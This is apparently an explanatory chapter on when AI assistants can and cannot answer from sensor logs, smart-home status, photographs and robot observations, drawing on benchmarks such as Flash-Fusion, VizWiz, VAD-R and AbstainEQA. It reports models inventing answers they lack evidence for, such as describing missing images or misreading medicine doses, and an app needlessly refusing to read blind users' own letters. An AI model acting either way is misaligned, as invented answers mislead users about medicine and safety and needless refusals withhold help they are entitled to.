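Gaps should be easier to find in a sensor log than in a camera's record of the day, because a log is usually a table with a named column for each quantity and a row for each reading. An assistant can check the columns before it answers. But it may be able to calculate a quantity that has no column, and a column with the right name may hold something other than what the user asked about.

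### Why heart rate is derivable and location is not

The earlier heart-rate and location examples come from Flash-Fusion, a system that Patherya and colleagues built for asking questions about sensor data. The heart-rate question is whether a patient had any bradycardia, an unusually slow heart rate, but the table holds only electrocardiogram (ECG) voltages. The location request, "Predict this user's location", is about WISDM, a dataset of accelerometer readings from 51 people.

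Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike in the ECG voltage. If the machine takes 200 readings a second and two spikes are 240 readings apart, the interval is 1.2 seconds and the heart rate is 60/1.2 = 50 beats per minute. Rates below 60 count as bradycardia, so an assistant can answer the question from the table.

A program can still get the calculation wrong. If it assumes 250 readings a second, the same interval becomes 0.96 seconds, the rate comes out at 62.5, and the program misses the slow heartbeat. If it averages the rate over a whole day, it may hide a short episode. It might even compare the raw voltage with 60, which would produce a meaningless answer.

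Location is different because no correct calculation exists. An accelerometer measures changes in motion, which software could in principle add up to estimate how far a phone has moved from where it started. But the table does not contain the starting point, and the same walk would produce the same readings in Leeds or Lima. The estimated distance also drifts quickly. A constant error of b in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error after ten minutes is

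½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres.

Patherya and colleagues warn that a language model may still train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on the accelerometer readings and report a location that nobody measured. WISDM labels its readings with activities such as walking, so the classifier might label long spells of sitting as "at home" when the person was in an office. The code would run without an error message because nothing in it checks whether the table contains information about places.

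### Checking the columns before planning an answer

Flash-Fusion makes that check before it plans a calculation. The software first builds a profile of the table, which lists each column's name, data type and summary statistics, such as the minimum, maximum and median. It also has a fixed list of 24 operations, including filtering rows, averaging a column and comparing groups. The language model receives the profile but not the full table. The model the team tested could take in only about 6 per cent of a day's ECG readings anyway.

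The system then tries to match each concept in the question to a column, or to something it can calculate from the columns using the permitted operations. If a concept has no match, the system rejects the question and names what is missing. For example, it would reject a question about which bus stop has the most boardings if the table had no passenger counts and no way to calculate them. One test question is whether female subjects are more likely to have a higher cadence when climbing stairs. Accelerometer readings could supply the cadence, but they do not show anyone's sex, so the question fails the check.

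If every concept has a match, the language model arranges the operations into a plan. Ordinary software checks that the columns exist, that their data types suit the operations, and that each step uses only results from earlier steps. It then runs the plan on the full table.

The paper follows the question "Is the northern half of the route rougher than the south?" through the whole process. The bus table has 1,219 readings but no column for roughness. It does have columns for latitude and acceleration variance, which measures how much the bus's acceleration fluctuated during each short period. The system matches "northern half" to latitude and uses acceleration variance as a proxy for "rougher".

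It finds the median latitude, 33.7767, which puts 609 readings in the north and 610 in the south. The average variance is 0.3703 in the north and 0.1631 in the south, so it answers that the northern half is rougher. It also reports the proxy, the dividing line and both averages.

Those details let the user spot weaknesses in the answer. The median divides the readings in half, not the road, so the dividing line would move north if the bus spent longer in traffic at the northern end and more readings came from there. Acceleration also fluctuates when a driver brakes hard or turns, so a smooth road with many traffic lights could look rough. That may not matter to a passenger choosing where to drink a coffee, but an engineer deciding which stretch to resurface would need to rule out braking.

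The check shows only that a question has a supported interpretation, not which meaning the user had in mind. Patherya and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave asking users what they meant to future work.

### How much the check improved accuracy

The team tested Flash-Fusion on WISDM, on 26 million rows of ECG data and on readings from a university bus fleet. They wrote 20 questions for each dataset: four were direct look-ups, eight required several steps of reasoning, four required predictions and four were out of scope, meaning they could not be answered from the table. With two paraphrases of each question, the total was 180. A language model marked the answers and gave credit on out-of-scope questions only if the system explicitly declined to answer.

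Flash-Fusion scored 92.2 per cent. The best of the four systems compared with it was ReAct, which uses a language model that alternates between reasoning and running code. It scored 76.1 per cent. The team had added an instruction telling ReAct to decline unanswerable questions, and with that it scored above 95 per cent on both direct questions and out-of-scope ones, such as those about missing columns. It scored below 70 per cent on reasoning and prediction.

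Direct and out-of-scope questions made up 40 per cent of the test. Even with perfect scores on both, Flash-Fusion could have gained less than 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points from them, so at least 14 of its 16.1 points of advantage must have come from reasoning and prediction questions.

Experiments with parts of the system removed also suggest that guidance on how to carry out a calculation mattered more than the check for missing columns. Without its store of earlier plans, Flash-Fusion scored 93.9 per cent. When the team also removed the step that narrows the list of operations, and then the planner's instructions and worked examples, it scored 74.4 per cent, slightly below ReAct.

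ReAct's result is encouraging for developers who cannot rebuild their assistant, because adding a single instruction is easy. But the test had only 12 distinct out-of-scope questions. By the rule of thumb used earlier for mushroom apps, a system that made no errors on 12 independent questions could still have an error rate of about 25 per cent. Checking a short list of columns is also easier than checking a robot's view of a house.

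### Benchmarks in which every question has an answer

Other tests of models on sensor data have not measured abstention. *SensorQA* (Reichman, Truxal and colleagues, 2025) pairs questions about daily life, such as "Did I have a meeting on Wednesday?", with data from 60 people's phones and watches. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about the health records of 200 people, with up to 500 days of measurements each. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has models judge whether anything is wrong in records of smart-home devices, some real and some computer-generated.

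| Test | Size | Best result | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Fusion, by Patherya and colleagues | 60 questions, each with two paraphrases | 92.2 per cent correct | 12 |
| SensorQA, by Reichman and colleagues | 5,648 questions | 28.0 per cent correct | none |
| WearableQA, by Lee and colleagues | 4,084 questions with ten options each | 72.9 per cent correct | none |
| SmartBench, by Zou and colleagues | 4,400 records | F1 score of 79.3 per cent for snapshots and 67.6 per cent for sequences | none |

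Every SensorQA question has an answer because paid workers looked at a graph of someone's labelled activities and wrote a question that could be answered from it. The best model, which had access to the graph, scored 28.0 per cent, while a model given only the question text scored 26.5 per cent. The text-only model must have relied on patterns in the questions, like the one that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions. These models are old and their low scores are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing scores with and without the sensor data is still a useful way to find out whether a system uses it. SensorQA's underlying phone data includes location, so "Where was I on Tuesday?" may be answerable from it, though not from WISDM.

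Scores on WearableQA depend much more on the data. When Lee and colleagues withheld the daily measurements, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 60.2 to 17.3 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. None of the ten options was "cannot tell", so the model had to guess even without the measurements. With that option added, the same experiment would test whether the model abstains when it lacks the data. The team also left out people for whom the answer was undefined or ambiguous, which makes marking reliable but removes cases in which an assistant should withhold an answer.

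Lee and colleagues also found signs that models answer from what is usual rather than from what the record contains. They asked models how strongly two of a person's measurements were related. GPT-5.4 was right 63.2 per cent of the time for pairs with an obvious connection, such as steps and active calories, but only 15.0 per cent for less obvious pairs, such as resting heart rate and stress, although the relationships were comparably strong. The 15.0 per cent figure is rough because it comes from only 29 questions. Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code raised its overall accuracy from 51.2 to 71.3 per cent, which supports Flash-Fusion's approach of leaving the arithmetic to software.

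SmartBench allows only two verdicts, normal or anomalous. Some of its records are snapshots of a home at one moment, and others are sequences of events. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a model's alarms that were right, with recall, the share of real anomalies that it caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score on sequences, 67.6 per cent, but it raised false alarms on 78.2 per cent of the normal ones. Half the sequences were anomalous, so a program that always raised an alarm would score 66.7 per cent, only 0.9 points lower. GPT-5 did much better on snapshots, with an F1 score of 79.0 per cent and false alarms on 5.5 per cent of normal cases. More recent models may well do better on both, but a test that allows only two verdicts, normal or anomalous, cannot show whether they recognize when a record is insufficient.

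### When the column exists but means something else

Zou and colleagues describe a smart lock as "locked" or "unlocked" according to which function the system last called. A column defined that way records the last command, not the position of the bolt. If someone asks "Is the door locked?", a check like Flash-Fusion's would accept the question because the table has a column about the lock with suitable values. Flash-Fusion's profile of the table has no entry for whether a value came from a sensor or a command.

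Health data has similar columns. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that wearables often convert raw signals into higher-level measures that are easier to interpret but less detailed. For example, the records in WearableQA include an average stress level. A watch has no sensor for worry, and typically calculates such a score from the heartbeat, which illness or exercise can also change. If the wearer asks "Was I anxious on Tuesday?", the assistant can report the score but should explain what it measures.

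*Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016), a post from the makers of Home Assistant, a widely used program for controlling household devices, uses the term "assumed state" for a status based on a command. Many televisions and air conditioners take instructions from an infrared remote control but send nothing back. After transmitting "on", the software can only record the device as on, without confirmation that the signal arrived.

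The record becomes wrong if something blocks the signal, the device has no power, or someone makes a change with the original remote control, which the software does not detect. Home Assistant's *Assume state* describes a way to correct the record for heating and cooling equipment without sending the device a command, but someone has to notice the mismatch first.

Other devices do report their status. Some report it only when the software polls them, so a change may go unnoticed until the next poll. Others send a message whenever their status changes, and the best also reply to each command with their new status. Even then, the software needs a time limit after which it treats a command as failed.

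### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Mistaking a command for a measurement contributed to the worst accident at an American commercial nuclear power plant. Early on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor cooling system at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

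A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed and did not act on other signs that it was open. The reactor went on losing coolant for more than two hours.

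The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and states that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy for valve position. The light worked correctly, but it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck, just as a refrigerator's current temperature would be the same however long the rice had stood out.

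The light was one of several causes. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the system was becoming too full. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left that water running, even with the valve open. It also criticized their training, the plant's confusing procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. A position sensor would have given the operators better evidence, but they would still have had to recognize what it meant.

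### "Is the door locked?"

A door is locked when it is closed and its bolt extends into the frame. A log of commands establishes neither. Suppose that a lock carries out 99 per cent of its commands, and that on 10 per cent of evenings someone later unlocks the door by hand without the system recording it. If the log's last entry is "locked", the probability that the door is still locked at bedtime is

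0.99 × 0.90 = 0.89, or 89 per cent.

The figures are invented, but in any home where people use the door, the probability that it is still locked falls with time while the log entry stays the same. An assistant that reads the entry out as "Yes, the door is locked" hides the chance that the command failed or that someone has unlocked the door since.

A reply from the lock is better evidence, but its value depends on what the lock checked before replying. Google asks makers of devices for its smart-home platform for a success rate of at least 99.5 per cent, partly so that its assistant does not confirm commands that a device has not yet carried out. Google counts a command as successful when it receives a valid response indicating that the device performed the action. If a lock sends that response as soon as its motor starts, the command could count as successful even if the bolt jams.

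A sensor on the bolt would detect the jam, but it could report "extended" while the door stands ajar. SmartBench includes a category of faults in which the lock and door readings are inconsistent. With sensors on both the bolt and the door, an assistant could answer, "Yes. The bolt is extended and the door is closed." With only a command log, it should say that it sent the lock command at 22:04 and has no confirmation.

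Developers may prefer to show the expected result immediately because waiting makes an app feel slow. In *Assume entity state after triggering a call* (2023), a user asks for a car to appear unlocked as soon as the software sends the command, and for the next status check to correct any error. Briefly showing a locked car as unlocked does little harm. If the same rule applied to locking, the app could show an unlocked car as locked while its owner walked away. The app could instead show "locking" until the car confirms.

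### "Is the oven off?"

An oven's recorded status may also be an assumption. Home Assistant's *Set switch power tracked state* gives an example in which the software records a patio heater as on when it detects a button press on the remote control. No sensor in the example measures whether the heater is producing heat. If a household tracked its oven that way, "off" would mean only that the last command or detected button press was for "off".

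Measured power is better evidence of whether an electric oven is on, but a single reading can mislead. The thermostat switches the heating element on and off to hold a temperature, so power use may drop almost to zero for a few minutes while the oven is still on. The assistant needs readings over a period longer than that cycle. For a gas oven, electrical power use is little help in determining whether the flame is lit.

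Temperature readings can help with both types. A single reading of 150 °C is ambiguous, because an oven stays hot long after someone turns it off. A steady fall from 180 to 90 °C over 40 minutes is good evidence that the heat is off, unless someone only lowered the setting. An assistant with that record could say that the oven has been cooling for 40 minutes, which is more informative than "off" and easier to check.

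If the only evidence of a device's state is a command it was sent, the assistant may be able to send the command again. In *Voice Assistants*, a discussion on Home Assistant's forum, a user complains that "turn it off" doesn't work when the software has wrongly recorded a light as off. The case for resending the command is even stronger for an oven, because a repeated "off" does almost no harm and a refusal based on a wrong record could leave the oven on.

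However, the repeated command has to mean "off". Many remote controls have one power button that switches a device off if it is on and on if it is off. Sending that signal again to an oven that is already off would turn it on, and without a sensor the assistant would record the oven as off.

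## Photographs that do not contain the answer

An assistant can check a table's column names before it answers, but a photograph has no such list of its contents. A sighted person usually notices if a label is out of frame or too blurred to read, but a blind person who photographs a packet to ask what is in it depends on the assistant to say that the picture doesn't show the answer.

### Questions from blind photographers

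VizWiz began in May 2011 as a phone app that let blind people take a photograph and record a spoken question about it. Over four years, 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), Gurari, Li and colleagues turned 31,173 of these questions into a dataset for testing AI models. They paid ten people to answer each question and gave them two ways to decline. "Unsuitable image" meant the photograph was too poor to use, and "unanswerable" meant the answer was not in it. For 28.63 per cent of the questions, at least half of the ten people gave one of these two replies.

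Several of the published examples concern food or medicine. "What type of pills are these?" and "What type of soup is this?" both received the reply "unsuitable image". Questions about an expiration date and an oven's temperature setting received the reply "unanswerable". The photographers could not tell when a picture was blurred or badly lit, when it missed the object, or when a finger covered the lens.

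Gurari and colleagues removed pictures showing prescriptions, faces or financial statements to protect privacy, so the dataset probably contains too few questions about medicine.

The results for AI models are old, but they show how much training data matters. Models trained on an earlier dataset, whose makers had assumed that every question had an answer, were right on only 6 to 7 per cent of the unanswerable VizWiz questions. Models trained on VizWiz reached about 80 per cent. Software could also predict fairly well from the photograph alone whether a question was answerable, because so many of the photographs were poor. Image quality gives no such clue when a photograph is sharp but shows the wrong side of a packet.

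In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues trained a selection function to estimate whether an answer was likely to be right. It did not estimate whether the photograph supported the answer, so it does not directly address that case either.

### How blind users check today's descriptions

Current apps such as Be My AI and Seeing AI use vision-language models, so users can ask follow-up questions about a photograph. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 551 diary entries from 20 blind and low-vision people who used a similar app for two weeks. The app ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Participants used it to identify medicines, confirm doses, check for allergens and judge whether food was done.

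The app's initial descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2 per cent of follow-up questions wrongly and withheld an answer to a further 10.8 per cent. When the task was to read text or graphics, 34.6 per cent of the follow-up answers contained invented information. This included wrong cooking times and medicine doses, such as 100 mg confused with 200 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, although all were experienced users of such tools.

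Blind users have several ways to check a description. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports that they run the same photograph through several apps, take another from a different angle, or use touch and other senses. When the stakes are high, they often ask a sighted person. They also notice things that don't fit, such as an accordion in a kitchen, but a misread dose is harder to notice because 200 mg sounds as plausible as 100 mg. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on how blind and low-vision people do 3D modelling, adds that some users treat AI as more authoritative than it is.

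A follow-up question can reveal whether a claim came from the picture. *ADCanvas* (2026) describes a tool that helps blind people write audio descriptions of videos. When one participant asked how a cake had been baked, the tool replied that it had been microwaved for 50 to 60 seconds at 1000 W. He then asked whether that part of the video showed a microwave, and the tool replied that it did not. The baking details may have been correct, but they did not belong in a description of what was on screen at that moment. Four of the tool's 68 answers to visual questions contained false information, so the answer to a follow-up question can also be wrong.

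Chen and colleagues built a prototype that makes comparing answers faster by sending a photograph to each of three models three times, then summarizing where the nine descriptions agree and differ. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this system as with a single description. Disagreement is a useful warning, but if the photograph shows only the front of a pill bottle, all nine descriptions may give the same, most common dose.

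### A missing picture or the wrong one

When an upload fails, the assistant receives no photograph but may describe one anyway, as Asadi and colleagues' tests showed. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) give examples of such replies in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, where they asked a range of models what was visible in an image and offered four options, but supplied no image.

For one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, GPT-5 chose a person's arm, and o3 chose a building. Only two of the 17 published replies pointed out that there was no picture. For the other question, Claude Opus 4.1 chose "the street" and described buildings and trees along it. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the instruction to choose an option may have encouraged guessing, but the replies do show that a model can give a specific answer without having a picture.

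The wording of the request also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that a model was markedly less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when it answered as though it had the image. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes a model more conservative. A developer who tests a model only by asking it to guess may therefore underestimate how well it can answer without the image.

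*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tests whether training can stop such answers. Its method shows a model each training question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of a different kind. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. The researchers also tried leaving out some of these examples when training one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

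| Images used in training | Unsupported answers, blank image | Unsupported answers, wrong image of same kind | Unsupported answers, wrong image of different kind | Right images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

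The second row shows a risk of adapting a model for a product. Extra training on questions that all had answers made the model answer almost every time, whatever the image. Adding blank images to the training taught it to decline questions about blank images, but few other unanswerable questions.

Across ten models, the full method reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. It also made models decline to answer some questions when the image did contain the answer, and how often this happened was less predictable. In four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point, the model declined to answer for 3.5 to 25 per cent of these images. One run of InternVL3-8B declined for 44.3 per cent.

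Blurring the right images raised refusals by a model trained on all four kinds from 22.2 to 74.8 per cent. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, since enough blur destroys the evidence. But blind people's photographs are often blurred, so developers would need to check that the model still answers when the text is legible.

### Why abstention recall is not enough

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a system abstains. A system that never answers anything would score 100 per cent, so a high figure does not by itself show good judgement. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) provides a nearly perfect example of this.

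One test used 300 pictures of things that do not exist, including AI-generated scenes and fictional characters, with five questions about each. One picture shows a robotic horse, and one of its questions is what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The prompt, which sometimes listed four wrong options first, told the models to return the number 5 if the answer was uncertain.

A list of plausible answers apparently encourages a model to choose one. An older open model called LLaVA abstained on more than 95 per cent of the questions without the list, but on at most 4 per cent with it. GPT-4o also abstained less when it had the list, and its rate for hybrids of animals and objects fell from 93 to 74 per cent.

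Saadat and colleagues then tried the prompt without options on 1,000 ordinary questions that did have answers. LLaVA abstained on 97.2 per cent of those too, compared with 96.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones. In an equal mixture of the two kinds, its abstention precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, would be

96.7 / (96.7 + 97.2) = 0.499, or about 50 per cent.

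Abstaining at random would do just as well. VisionTrap also differs from the case of someone asking about the dose on a photographed pill bottle. VisionTrap's questions have no answer because the robotic horse is imaginary, but the bottle has a dose printed on it, perhaps on the side facing away from the camera.

### Clear photographs that lack the evidence

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a test closer to that situation. Their dataset, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them answerable. In 52 per cent of the unanswerable cases the relevant detail was too small or too low in resolution, and in 44 per cent it was hidden or otherwise not visible. Other details were outside the frame or in unreadable text. Some questions had more than one of these problems.

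AI models wrote the questions and checked them, so He and Chen had a person inspect 100 examples, of which 93 were correct. They also tried to remove accidental clues. In an earlier test, researchers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a simple classifier identified those tables with over 99 per cent accuracy without seeing the question. Similar classifiers did no better than chance on VAD-R when given only the question or only the image.

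He and Chen tested 11 models on 300 of the questions in two ways. In the first, the model received the photograph and the question and simply replied. In the second, it had to judge whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, replying only "yes" or "no". The results for four of the more recent models were:

| Model | Abstention recall, replying directly | Abstention recall, asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted, replying directly | Answerable questions accepted, asked to judge |
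|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.1% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 100% | 93.3% |

When the 11 models replied directly, even the best abstained on fewer than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. They did especially badly on counting. GPT-5.4-mini abstained on 1.6 per cent of the unanswerable counting questions, compared with 41.7 per cent of those about where something was. Most of these models are smaller and cheaper, and the largest current ones may do better, but a phone app that has to respond quickly may well use a small one.

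A developer could first ask the model whether the photograph contains the answer, and let it answer the question only if it replies "yes". With GPT-5.4-mini, this check would catch most unanswerable questions while blocking about a tenth of the answerable ones. With Claude-Haiku-4.5, it would block more than 60 per cent of the answerable ones, so developers need to test the check on each model.

### An internal signal that does not reach the answer

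The gap between the two results suggests that a model may process evidence about whether a question is answerable but not use that evidence in a direct reply. To look for such evidence, He and Chen examined the hidden states of two open models, which are the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer for an input. They recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model produced its first word.

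For a given layer, let μ_A be the average hidden state for answerable training questions and μ_U the average for unanswerable ones. The difference μ_A − μ_U gives a direction. For a new question with hidden state h, the researchers measured how far h lies along that direction from the midpoint of the two averages:

z = (h − (μ_A + μ_U)/2) · (μ_A − μ_U) / (‖μ_A − μ_U‖ σ)

Here σ puts the scores on a common scale. The hidden state is on the answerable side when z is positive and on the unanswerable side when z is negative.

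In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a direction found when the model was judging answerability also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions when it was replying directly. A randomly chosen answerable question scored higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 90 per cent of the time. Yet the model abstained on only 13.3 per cent of unanswerable questions when it replied directly.

He and Chen suggest that this signal has little effect on the reply because training has so consistently rewarded models for producing answers, but they did not test that explanation directly. The measurement shows that information useful for abstaining is available before the model starts to reply, but not that the model has a concept of missing evidence. The direction might partly reflect features that often accompany missing evidence, such as small or partly hidden objects.

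The Rep2Act method makes the model decide whether to answer before it writes anything else. A small classifier reads the hidden states and estimates the probability that the question is answerable. The model's preference between two tokens, A for answer and U for unanswerable, gives a second estimate. The system takes a weighted average of the two and inserts A if the result is at least 0.5 and U otherwise. With equal weights, estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.45, so the system would abstain.

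After choosing a token, the model writes its reasoning and reply. Training penalizes the model if the margin between A and U is narrow, or if the correct reasoning and reply are not clearly more likely after the right token than after the wrong one. Without the second penalty, a model may choose U and then answer the question anyway.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly abstained on 129 of the 150 unanswerable test questions, up from 20, which raised its abstention recall from 13.3 to 86.0 per cent. But it answered only 130 of the 150 answerable questions (86.67 per cent), down from all 150. This measure records only whether the model answered, so some of its earlier answers to the other 20 may have been wrong.

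Most of the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 53.3 to 56.8 per cent on one outside dataset and from 50.6 to 55.4 per cent on another. Those datasets make questions unanswerable in other ways, such as editing the image or changing the question. Accuracy on three standard sets of image questions changed by less than one percentage point.

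A model's internal signals may also help identify why its answer is likely to be wrong. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of four open models to distinguish errors caused by poor images, unrecognized subjects and missing facts. One model misidentified Mukden Palace as the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another example, the model recognized a moth but assigned it to the wrong continent. The first error calls for help with recognition and the second for a reference source. Choosing a remedy based on the predicted cause raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points in an early experiment, although the signal for missing facts was weak.

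### Scores that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks reward guessing also applies to photographs. Suppose two apps each receive 100 photographs with questions, and 28 of the photographs do not contain the answer, close to the share in VizWiz. App A always answers. It gets 65 of the 72 answerable questions right and guesses 3 of the unanswerable ones correctly, for a total of 68 right and 32 wrong. App B abstains on 25 of the unanswerable questions and 8 of the answerable ones. Of the rest, it gets 59 right and 8 wrong.

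| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 32 | 8 |
| Abstained | 0 | 33 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 68 | 59 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | 36 | 51 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −28 | 35 |

If a right answer earns one point and an error loses c points, the two apps score the same when 68 − 32c = 59 − 8c, which gives c = 0.375. App A is the better choice only if an error loses fewer points than that.

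Han and colleagues' work contains a real example of this incentive. Before the usual training with images, they trained models on the text of image questions without the images. This raised one model's average score on 16 visual benchmarks from 38.64 to 39.56 per cent, with the largest gain on questions about knowledge. Scores for reading text and charts fell. Han and colleagues advise against making this standard practice because a model should notice when an image is missing, but a developer looking only at the average score would have reason to adopt it.

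CRAG-MM, a test that Meta released in 2025, has about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations, and many of its images show the first-person view from a wearable camera. It penalizes errors by scoring a wrong answer as −1, a missing answer as 0 and a right answer as 1. An overall score of 32 per cent could come from a system that answers 32 per cent of the questions, all correctly, or from one that answers every question and gets 34 per cent wrong. Users would have very different experiences with these two systems, so a report should give the share of wrong answers as well as the overall score.

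Under Chow's rule, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile once the chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent. That threshold may suit a tourist asking about a building, but it is far too low for someone asking about a pill.

Models that reason better are not necessarily better at declining to answer. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of text questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. They found that training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. The test uses no photographs and predates today's models, but the direct replies that He and Chen collected in 2026 show that the problem persists with images.

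### What a needless refusal costs

A sighted person who gets no answer about a jar can pick it up and read the label. A blind person may have to wait for someone else to read it, so a refusal can be worth less than zero. The earlier formula for the threshold, (a + c)/(1 + c), shows how much this matters. Suppose that being left without an answer is half as bad as a right answer is good, so a = −0.5:

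| Question | Cost of an error, c | Threshold if a refusal costs nothing | Threshold if a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these shirts is blue? | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Which soup is this? | 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| What dose is on this bottle? | 19 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

The values assigned to each mistake are invented, but the pattern is general. A user having no other way to see is a strong reason to offer an uncertain answer about a shirt, but a much weaker reason to offer one about a dose. With a single level of caution, the assistant would refuse too many questions about clothes or too few about medicine. With a probability of 0.3 for the shirt, it should still say that it is guessing, so that the user can decide whether that matters.

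The share of refusals that are mistaken also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Half of the VAD-R questions were unanswerable, compared with 28.63 per cent in VizWiz. If the Rep2Act model performed equally well on 1,000 questions with the VizWiz mix, it would abstain correctly on about 246 and needlessly on about 95. More than a quarter of its refusals would then withhold an answer that the photograph contained, compared with about 13 per cent in the balanced test.

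Apps sometimes refuse to answer even when the photograph contains the answer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that their app sometimes declined to identify names or addresses on participants' correspondence, but read out salaries and medical labels with full names for other participants. A sighted person can read their own post without anyone's permission. Refusing to read legible text to a blind person makes them no safer from error and leaves them dependent on someone else to read their letters.

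## Household robots asked about things they have not seen

A household robot, unlike an assistant studying a photograph, can see more by moving, so what it can answer depends on where it has been. In the bathroom example from Wu and colleagues, the robot told an elderly user that the floor was dry without having entered the room. A robot that had just driven through the bathroom could easily have answered the same question, "Is the bathroom floor wet?" The wording doesn't show whether the robot has seen the room, so the robot has to check its record of where it has been before it answers.

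AbstainEQA (Wu et al., December 2025) measures how often models decline questions they cannot answer. *Answering Without Arriving* (November 2026) examines whether a robot's correct answers came from anything it saw.

### How AbstainEQA works

Wu and colleagues first surveyed 50 volunteers and found that 32.4 per cent of the questions called for abstention. Two annotators tried to answer each question from the video. A question counted as unanswerable if both concluded that nobody could answer it, and a third person settled disagreements. People who live with a robot may ask a different mix of questions, since they have little reason to ask about a sofa in plain view.

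For the test, annotators wrote 1,636 questions that call for abstention. The team combined them with 1,636 answerable questions from *OpenEQA*, an earlier test by Majumdar and colleagues (2024), and had a language model write five versions of each. In most of the test, the model being tested receives a fixed series of images from a walk through a home. In a smaller part, with 184 questions of each kind, a simulated robot explores before it answers.

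Small changes in wording can determine whether a question is answerable. In a room with several objects on the wall, "What is the object on the wall?" could refer to any of them, but "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" has one answer.

GPT-4o classified each reply as an abstention or an answer. A hedged guess such as "Most likely red" counted as an answer. Judged against human classifications, GPT-4o identified 85 per cent of abstentions, and 95 per cent of the replies it classed as abstentions were correctly classed. If those rates held throughout, a measured abstention rate of 42.79 per cent would correspond to a true rate of about 48 per cent (42.79 × 0.95 / 0.85).

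### Sensor limits and unclear questions

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an abstention recall of 42.79 per cent, compared with 91.17 per cent for people. The results varied greatly between the five types of question:

| Type of question | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.30% | 51.90% | 2.62% | 99.10% |
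| Physical interaction needed | What is inside the closed box? | 60.90% | 25.07% | 1.19% | 98.74% |
| False presupposition | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (There is no bear.) | 39.71% | 13.24% | 0.88% | 94.19% |
| Unclear reference | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 4.40% | 3.66% | 0.00% | 88.55% |
| Personal preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.12% | 13.37% | 0.29% | 75.23% |
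| All types | | 42.79% | 22.19% | 1.04% | 91.17% |

Only the top two question types concern things the robot's sensors could not reach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average recall on these two types, weighted equally, was about 74 per cent. Its overall recall is much lower, mainly because the model picked one of several cabinets or gave an opinion about a painting. Even people gave an opinion on about a quarter of the preference questions, and a robot does little harm by praising a painting.

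The overall figure therefore understates how well the best model identified the limits of its sensors. The model still answered about four in ten questions that required someone to open, move or operate something.

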